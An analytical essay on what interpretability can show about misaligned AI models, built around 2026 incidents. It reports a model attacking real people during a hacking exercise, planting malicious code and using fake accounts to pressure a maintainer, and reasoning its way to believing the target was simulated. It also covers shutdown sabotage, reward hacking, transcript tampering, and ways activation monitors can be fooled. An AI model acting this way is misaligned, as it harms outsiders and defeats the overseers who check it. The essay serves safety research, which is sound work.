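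The most informative evidence came from an experiment in which Anthropic took a checkpoint of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with more environments that reward appropriate restraint, such as accepting that a task is impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early forms of these environments out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now calls this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

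This experiment shows that such training reduces biased reasoning, but it doesn't show that a lack of it caused the problem. The checkpoint midway through training already averaged about 5.2, so the tendency was present before the two versions diverged. Anthropic suspects that training on tasks where models can cheat is an important source of this kind of behaviour. In another exercise, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked a simulated outside company in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's production models did. Learning to cheat may therefore have caused the behaviour here, but this result doesn't establish that it did.

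### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In a separate incident, nobody had told the models that they were offline, so that could not excuse their actions. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, had deliberately given models internet access for a hacking exercise. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, which occurred in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

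UK AISI was more careful at first than Anthropic had been. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute said in August it did not yet know when the model had understood that its actions were real. In October it published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, in which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resampled the incident from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary that a model receives after compaction, such as that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. Separately, they asked it whether continuing would harm a real person.

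After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued attacking in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. "Attacking" includes preparing an attack, so the results don't show that it would always have submitted the code.

In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, one clear statement that a host was real was enough to stop the original plan. The difference may be due to where the information appeared. Anthropic's statement was in the latest tool output, while the clarifications were in a summary of earlier work. Anthropic had already found that reminders lose much of their effect within a few turns. The model was also further into its plan in the British case.

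Järviniemi and colleagues then asked models whether the maintainer was real and examined the reasons they gave, listing 15 kinds of invalid argument. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such a file. In 12%, it cited the date being in 2026. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is good evidence of motivated reasoning, because ordinary mistakes should sometimes support the opposite conclusion, and less capable Claude models made fewer of these invalid arguments.

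Other models showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked after saying that an attack would harm a real person. But the gap depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

The institute also built 100 new scenarios to test whether the behaviour occurred outside this transcript. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. Some of this improvement may be because the newer Claude models recognised the test. Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, and the newer models suspected this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not confidently attribute the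 improvement to better alignment.

Neither investigation was fully independent of the models it studied. Anthropic was examining its own product and used language models to grade much of the evidence, while UK AISI used Opus 5 both to run its simulations and to classify the results. METR, an outside evaluation organisation that also reviewed Anthropic's risk report, agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents with access to more transcripts and to employees. Järviniemi and colleagues were also sharing their transcripts with METR, but METR had not yet released its findings on the incidents when they published.

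### When internal evidence adds something

Researchers can sometimes find the cause of a worrying action without looking inside the model. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged a script that was about to shut down their computer, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, investigated this in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish a series of maths problems, which the shutdown would have interrupted. When the researchers made clear in the instructions that allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems, Gemini stopped sabotaging the script, and so did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

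Changing the instructions was enough to test the two explanations because they predicted different results. Clarifying the instructions should have removed confusion about priorities, but not a drive for self-preservation strong enough to override instructions. A weaker drive that clear instructions could override would also fit the result, and Palisade later found models that interfered even when told explicitly not to. The conclusion therefore applies only to the models and set-up that the DeepMind researchers tested.

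Most of what we know about the Claude incidents also came from changing what the models read. Editing the transcripts showed that permission affected what Opus 4.7 did and that hints that the situation was real were not enough to stop Mythos 5. The activation readouts added little to either finding. They bear on the narrower question of whether Mythos 5 had convinced itself that it was in a simulation, or represented the truth internally and wrote something else. Both accounts fit the resampling results. The difference matters to developers because a monitor that reads activations could expose a pretence, but if the self-deception was complete, it would find the same false belief that appears in the chain of thought.

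Researchers could separate these accounts by strengthening or suppressing the model's representation of a real environment while resampling, and comparing the effect with that of random directions. If suppressing it did not change what the model wrote or did, the readouts would lose most of their significance.

Internal evidence may matter more for newer models, because they are harder to study by re-enacting incidents. Any safe re-enactment of an attack has to be a simulation, and a model that notices this is no longer in the situation researchers want to study. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident for this reason. In the 100 new scenarios, the model wrote in 89% of runs that its tool outputs were fabricated.

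## From an explanation to grounds for trust

Researchers who study an incident want to know why a model did something, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it will behave acceptably in future. An explanation of past behaviour supports a judgement about future behaviour only if several further conditions hold.

1. The cause that researchers found is real.
2. It accounts for most of the behaviour.
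3. It also operates in situations that nobody has tested.
4. People can judge whether it is acceptable.
5. All of this stays true as models become more capable.

The argument needs all five premises, so modest doubts about each add up. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is only 59%. If any premise is false, the model may still be safe, but the explanation is no longer a good reason to think so.

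### A check that doesn't depend on behaviour

The best-known case for seeking this kind of trust is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei compares testing a model for deceit through its behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may tell you something, but it is obviously unreliable. His long-term aim is a "brain scan" that would probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would use it as doctors use an MRI, to diagnose a problem and then check whether the treatment worked.

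Amodei also compares interpretability to a test set, the examples that developers keep out of training to measure what a model has really learned. Training can teach a model to appear aligned, and examining its internals would be a separate check. Training the model against a readout of its internals can spoil this check, because the model may learn to change the readout without changing the behaviour.

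The value of a clean scan depends on how often the scan finds a problem when there is one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that the scan never raises a false alarm.

| Share of hidden aims that the scan finds | Chance of a hidden aim after a clean scan |
|---|---|
| 13% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

The rate in the first row is close to the success rate of the auditing agents that used a natural language autoencoder without access to the training data. At that rate, a clean result should hardly change anyone's mind about whether the model has a problem. According to Amodei, Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was willing to bet strongly on a reliable diagnostic only within 5–10 years, and worried that extremely capable systems could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

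### Real causes and incomplete explanations

The best evidence that a cause is real is an intervention with a specific, predicted result. When researchers replaced the "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento", a result they would have been unlikely to predict from a mistaken explanation. But incompatible explanations can pass the same tests. Anthropic had to withdraw its first explanation of the July incidents after running better experiments.

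A developer can accept several competing explanations if all of them predict safe behaviour. But the explanations may make different predictions about untested situations, so this reply makes the first premise easier to accept and makes the argument depend more on the third.

The second premise holds for a few small networks, where researchers have explained nearly everything and compact proofs use worst-case bounds for the rest. For large models, the usual measures of coverage can mislead because they are averages. If an explanation fails only on prompts containing a trigger, and the trigger appears in one prompt in a million, the explanation is right 99.9999% of the time but misses the behaviour that matters for trust.

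Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, made a related argument in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). To show that a model isn't deceptive, researchers would have to rule out deceptive computation everywhere, including in the parts their tools don't explain. Looking for deceptive computation and finding none is much weaker evidence than ruling it out. Nanda doesn't think behavioural tests are reliable enough either, and recommends using interpretability as one layer of defence among several. In an interview on Wiblin's podcast, he said he saw no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

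In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott regard neural networks as complex systems, like the weather, whose behaviour comes from a huge number of weak interactions. A large model can take up a terabyte, and they doubt that anyone could compress it into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They would rather start from broad patterns in a model's representations and learn to control those.

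This is a strong objection to explaining a whole model, but a weaker one to explaining part of it. Meteorologists can explain why a front brings rain without tracking every molecule of air. The circuit for closing brackets was also small enough to read, and researchers used it to correctly predict mistakes on new inputs. However, meteorologists find out every day whether yesterday's forecast was right. Someone who predicts that a model won't deceive its developers may get no such feedback, particularly if the deception is rare and successful.

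### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They don't rule out that this could work with more time. They now choose a real safety goal and then a "proxy task", an objective task that shows whether they are getting closer to the goal. Success on a good proxy task would change their minds about their progress.

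The change came partly from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders in 2024. They had mostly measured how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations from a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before the features became useful. The team learned more from testing autoencoders on practical tasks. In one test, contrary to their prediction, ordinary probes did better than the autoencoders on unfamiliar prompts.

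Their main example of the new approach is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which steering the model against awareness of being tested raised misbehaviour from 0% to roughly 8%. They say that Anthropic had lost its ability to evaluate the model and that interpretability researchers restored it. The experiment doesn't fully support this claim, because the steering itself may have caused some of the misbehaviour. Tasks with numerical results are better than tasks without them, but researchers still have to work out what the results mean.

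The pragmatic turn has critics on both sides. Hendrycks, who had left interpretability out of an earlier list of research problems, commented under the post that the outcome was "entirely foreseeable" and that the field had deferred too much to prominent researchers. Another commenter thinks the team gave up too much, because important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that interpretability now has to compete with methods that need fewer resources and only read a model's outputs, so the work that survives will be whatever improves a score, even if nobody understands the model any better.

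Nanda, Engels and colleagues reply that researchers easily fool themselves without empirical feedback, and their record with sparse autoencoders is good evidence of this. They still allow exploratory projects tied to a testable problem. But the objection in *The pragmatic interpretability trap* matters for trust. A developer who can lower a model's rate of misbehaviour by steering, but doesn't know why the steering works, has little reason to expect it to work on the next model or in a different situation.

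### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A model in use will encounter situations that no one has tested, so a developer would like to know in each case whether the familiar mechanism still produces its behaviour. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, proposed a way to check this in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

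The standard illustration is an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. People judge its plans by whether a camera will show the diamond in place. In the cases they have checked, the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. A new plan might put a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens. The predicted image would be the same but for a different reason, and the proposal is to detect that difference.

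1. Collect cases in which people have good reason to think the model behaved well.
2. Find an explanation of why the model produced its outputs in those cases.
3. On a new input, check whether the same explanation accounts for the output.
4. If it doesn't, block the action or send it for review.

The explanation can be a mathematical object far too long for anyone to read. People would only have to judge whether the original cases were good, so the proposal avoids relying on much of the fourth premise. It also uses a check on every run instead of assuming that the mechanism will carry over to new situations.

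Nobody knows how to carry out the second step for a large model. Experiments have therefore used statistical substitutes, which measure how unusual a model's activations are. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where h is the new activation, μ is the average activation over the trusted cases, and Σ describes how the activations normally vary together. Suppose two numbers in the activation have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1, then d² is about 1. If one is 1 and the other −1, then d² is 20. Neither value is unusual, but the combination is.

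Early results were mixed. In 2023, Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose studied models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. An anomaly detector separated the untruthful cases from the truthful ones with a score of about 0.95, where guessing would give 0.5. The same year, Fabien Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research built four datasets that resemble the vault problem more closely, in which the task is to determine whether an outcome really occurred or someone tampered with the measurements. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

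Detectors that read activations can also be fooled. In 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that would make a model comply with harmful requests while its activations looked harmless. Against probes for harmful content, they could often cut the detection rate from 100% to 0% while 90% of their jailbreaks still worked. Similar attacks worked against anomaly detectors.

These experiments show that unusual behaviour often comes with unusual activations, at least when researchers have planted the behaviour and nobody is trying to hide it. They provide little evidence about Christiano's proposal, because none of the detectors contained an explanation of why the model behaved well. A statistical detector can miss a new mechanism that produces ordinary-looking activations, but a detector based on an explanation might catch it.

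The proposal has two difficulties. A detector that flags every new mechanism would raise many false alarms, because a capable model may solve a new problem in a new but acceptable way. More dangerously, the detector could miss harmful behaviour that uses familiar mechanisms. When Mythos 5 attacked real systems, it was probably using much the same skills and persistence that it used in legitimate exercises, so a detector built from those exercises might have found nothing unusual. A defender of the proposal could answer that a full explanation of the exercises would include the fact that their targets were simulated. That only helps if the explanation covers the model's surroundings, or if the model represents the difference between real and simulated targets.

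### Probes for reward hacking

Researchers have made more practical progress by looking for one known problem at a time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring for unsafe cognition as one of the uses researchers are still working towards. A recent attempt concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted, for example by copying an answer key.

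Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) begins by measuring how common reward hacking is. The researchers ran three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents, and found reward hacking in 50–96% of rollouts (complete attempts at a task). Their definition is broad enough to include reasoning about hidden tests, and reciting a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem independently. The figure therefore doesn't mean that half of all attempts involved anything like an attack.

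The researchers then looked for a direction in the activations that accompanies this behaviour. They subtracted one average activation from another, using simple synthetic examples of code, much as others have done to find a direction for refusal. To check what the direction represents, they searched ordinary web text for the passages that activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design processors to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described a system for converting aerial photographs into street maps, which cheated by hiding information in a nearly invisible signal. Neither passage resembles a simple coding exercise, so the direction seems to represent a general idea of gaming a measure.

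According to Goodfire, probes detect this signal well, even on kinds of data they were not trained on, and catch cases that a language model reading the chain of thought misses. They also need little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. This matters because developers now have very large numbers of transcripts to check. After the July incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. A developer can also use a probe during training to pause a suspicious run, or to find broken tasks that encourage cheating and repair them.

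None of this requires knowing why the model cheats, because a correlation is enough for detection. But the title's claim that models "know" what they are doing needs some care. The web passages suggest what the direction represents, but researchers would have to suppress the direction to test whether the model uses it in deciding whether to cheat. It is also unclear whether the signal appears when a model has convinced itself that a shortcut is allowed, as Mythos 5 sometimes seemed to do.

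A probe's usefulness also depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a probe catches 90% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. If half the runs involve cheating, about 98% of the flagged runs are real cases. If only one run in a thousand does, about 4% are, and reviewers will spend nearly all their time on false alarms. Reward hacking in training is common enough that this matters little. Detecting a rare and serious form of misconduct would require a far more accurate probe, and there would be few real examples to train it on.

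### Judging whether a cause is acceptable

In some areas, people have already agreed on which causes are acceptable. A lender must not turn down a mortgage application because of the applicant's race, so a researcher who found that a feature representing race influenced a model's refusals would know that those refusals had an unacceptable cause. Amodei notes that the law requires lenders to explain such decisions, which keeps opaque models out of this market.

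There is no such agreement for AI agents. A coding agent is useful partly because it tries another approach when the first one fails. The same tendency led Anthropic's internal research model to break into an unrelated company when it could not reach its target. Someone who found the mechanism behind this persistence couldn't call it good or bad without knowing which approaches the model was allowed to use, which depends on the model's situation, not its activations.

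In practice, people also judge a description of the mechanism rather than the mechanism. In the investigation of Mythos 5, the phrase "building a justification for continuing" may only have summarised what the model was writing, although it sounds like evidence of dishonesty. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the same complaint about natural language autoencoders, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the tool may invent the thoughts that a monitor is looking for. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. A fluent explanation may persuade a developer to relax other safeguards when a bare score would not.

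The fourth premise is easier to defend if the aim is to reject unsafe models rather than approve safe ones. People don't need to evaluate every mechanism to recognise that a plan to disable a monitor is unacceptable. Amodei thinks interpretability is the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that a model is dangerous. One well-tested finding could justify cancelling a release, but a hundred harmless mechanisms couldn't justify going ahead, because the next one might be dangerous. Evidence of danger contributes to safety, but it doesn't provide the grounds for trust that the original argument was meant to establish.

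### What changes as models become more capable

Written reasoning has been one of the most useful sources of evidence about advanced models, but it is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for detecting misbehaviour than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

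A likely reason is that a model can do only so much computation before it produces the next token. When a problem needs more steps than that allows, the model has to write some of them down, where a monitor can read them. As models learn to do more steps internally, they need to write down fewer. A model that solves a problem without writing out its steps isn't necessarily hiding anything, but it leaves developers less to check. There is also some evidence of active concealment. Goodfire notes that models involved in the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tried to tamper with their own transcripts to hide what they had done.

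This makes internal evidence more necessary but no easier to obtain. The silent steps are in the activations, but there are more steps to explain, and larger models also use more neurons on each token. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

Anthropic's interpretability team has responded by concentrating on problems that developers face now. In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey attributes this partly to the decline of written reasoning and partly to recent misconduct by AI systems. Investigations of that misconduct often depend on what the model was thinking when it acted, or on what in its context led to the decision. The team has struggled to produce a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but has had more success translating activations into text.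 Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. This is well short of Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027, now a month away, but it is more than anyone could do when he set the goal.

The most hopeful argument for the fifth premise is that the same progress produces AI models that are better at investigating other models. AI agents now write descriptions of neurons and, as in the audits by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, investigate other models from start to finish. If each new generation can do this work better and with fewer resources than the last, the number of mechanisms to examine may stop being the main obstacle.

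But then people have to trust the investigators. An agent from the same family as the model it audits may share its blind spots, and could overlook a bad argument because it finds the argument convincing too. If it shares a hidden aim with that model, it might conceal what it finds. Measuring how often an agent finds problems developers have planted is a good check on its competence, but a poorer check on its honesty, because an agent that recognised the planted problem as a test could report it and stay silent about a real one. Barez and colleagues recommend guardrails for automated interpretability and a combination of automated and human analysis. Human reviewers will be able to repeat only a small share of the agent's work, so they would need to choose cases it couldn't predict.

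### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic had to make such a judgement about whether misalignment in its models could lead to a catastrophe. The resulting report is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post that analyses it. The report's argument about misalignment consists of eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. Anthropic gives four kinds of support for the second claim.

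- Earlier Anthropic models provide experience of how such models usually turn out.
- Anthropic has studied training processes that people deliberately designed to produce misalignment.
- Anthropic has examined the training that these particular models received.
- Anthropic has carried out an alignment assessment of the models.

Interpretability is part of Anthropic's alignment assessments, so it mainly supports the claim that the models are not misaligned. Other claims concern what would happen if they were, and rely on safeguards such as monitoring and restricted computer environments. The overall argument could therefore still hold even if the interpretability evidence failed.

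METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the safeguards or the alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

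The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not examine the models or repeat any experiments. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A closer examination might have raised or lowered their confidence in the internal evidence.

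METR's judgement hardly depends on the five premises. If a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, we can conclude that it won't cause one without knowing why it behaves well. This is a good reason for trust, but it stops applying as models become more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, suggests that this may already be happening. METR had much more access for that review, including to extensive data that Anthropic has not made public. It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Once limited ability no longer rules out a catastrophe, a developer will need either safeguards that would hold against a misaligned model or much better evidence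 that the model is aligned.
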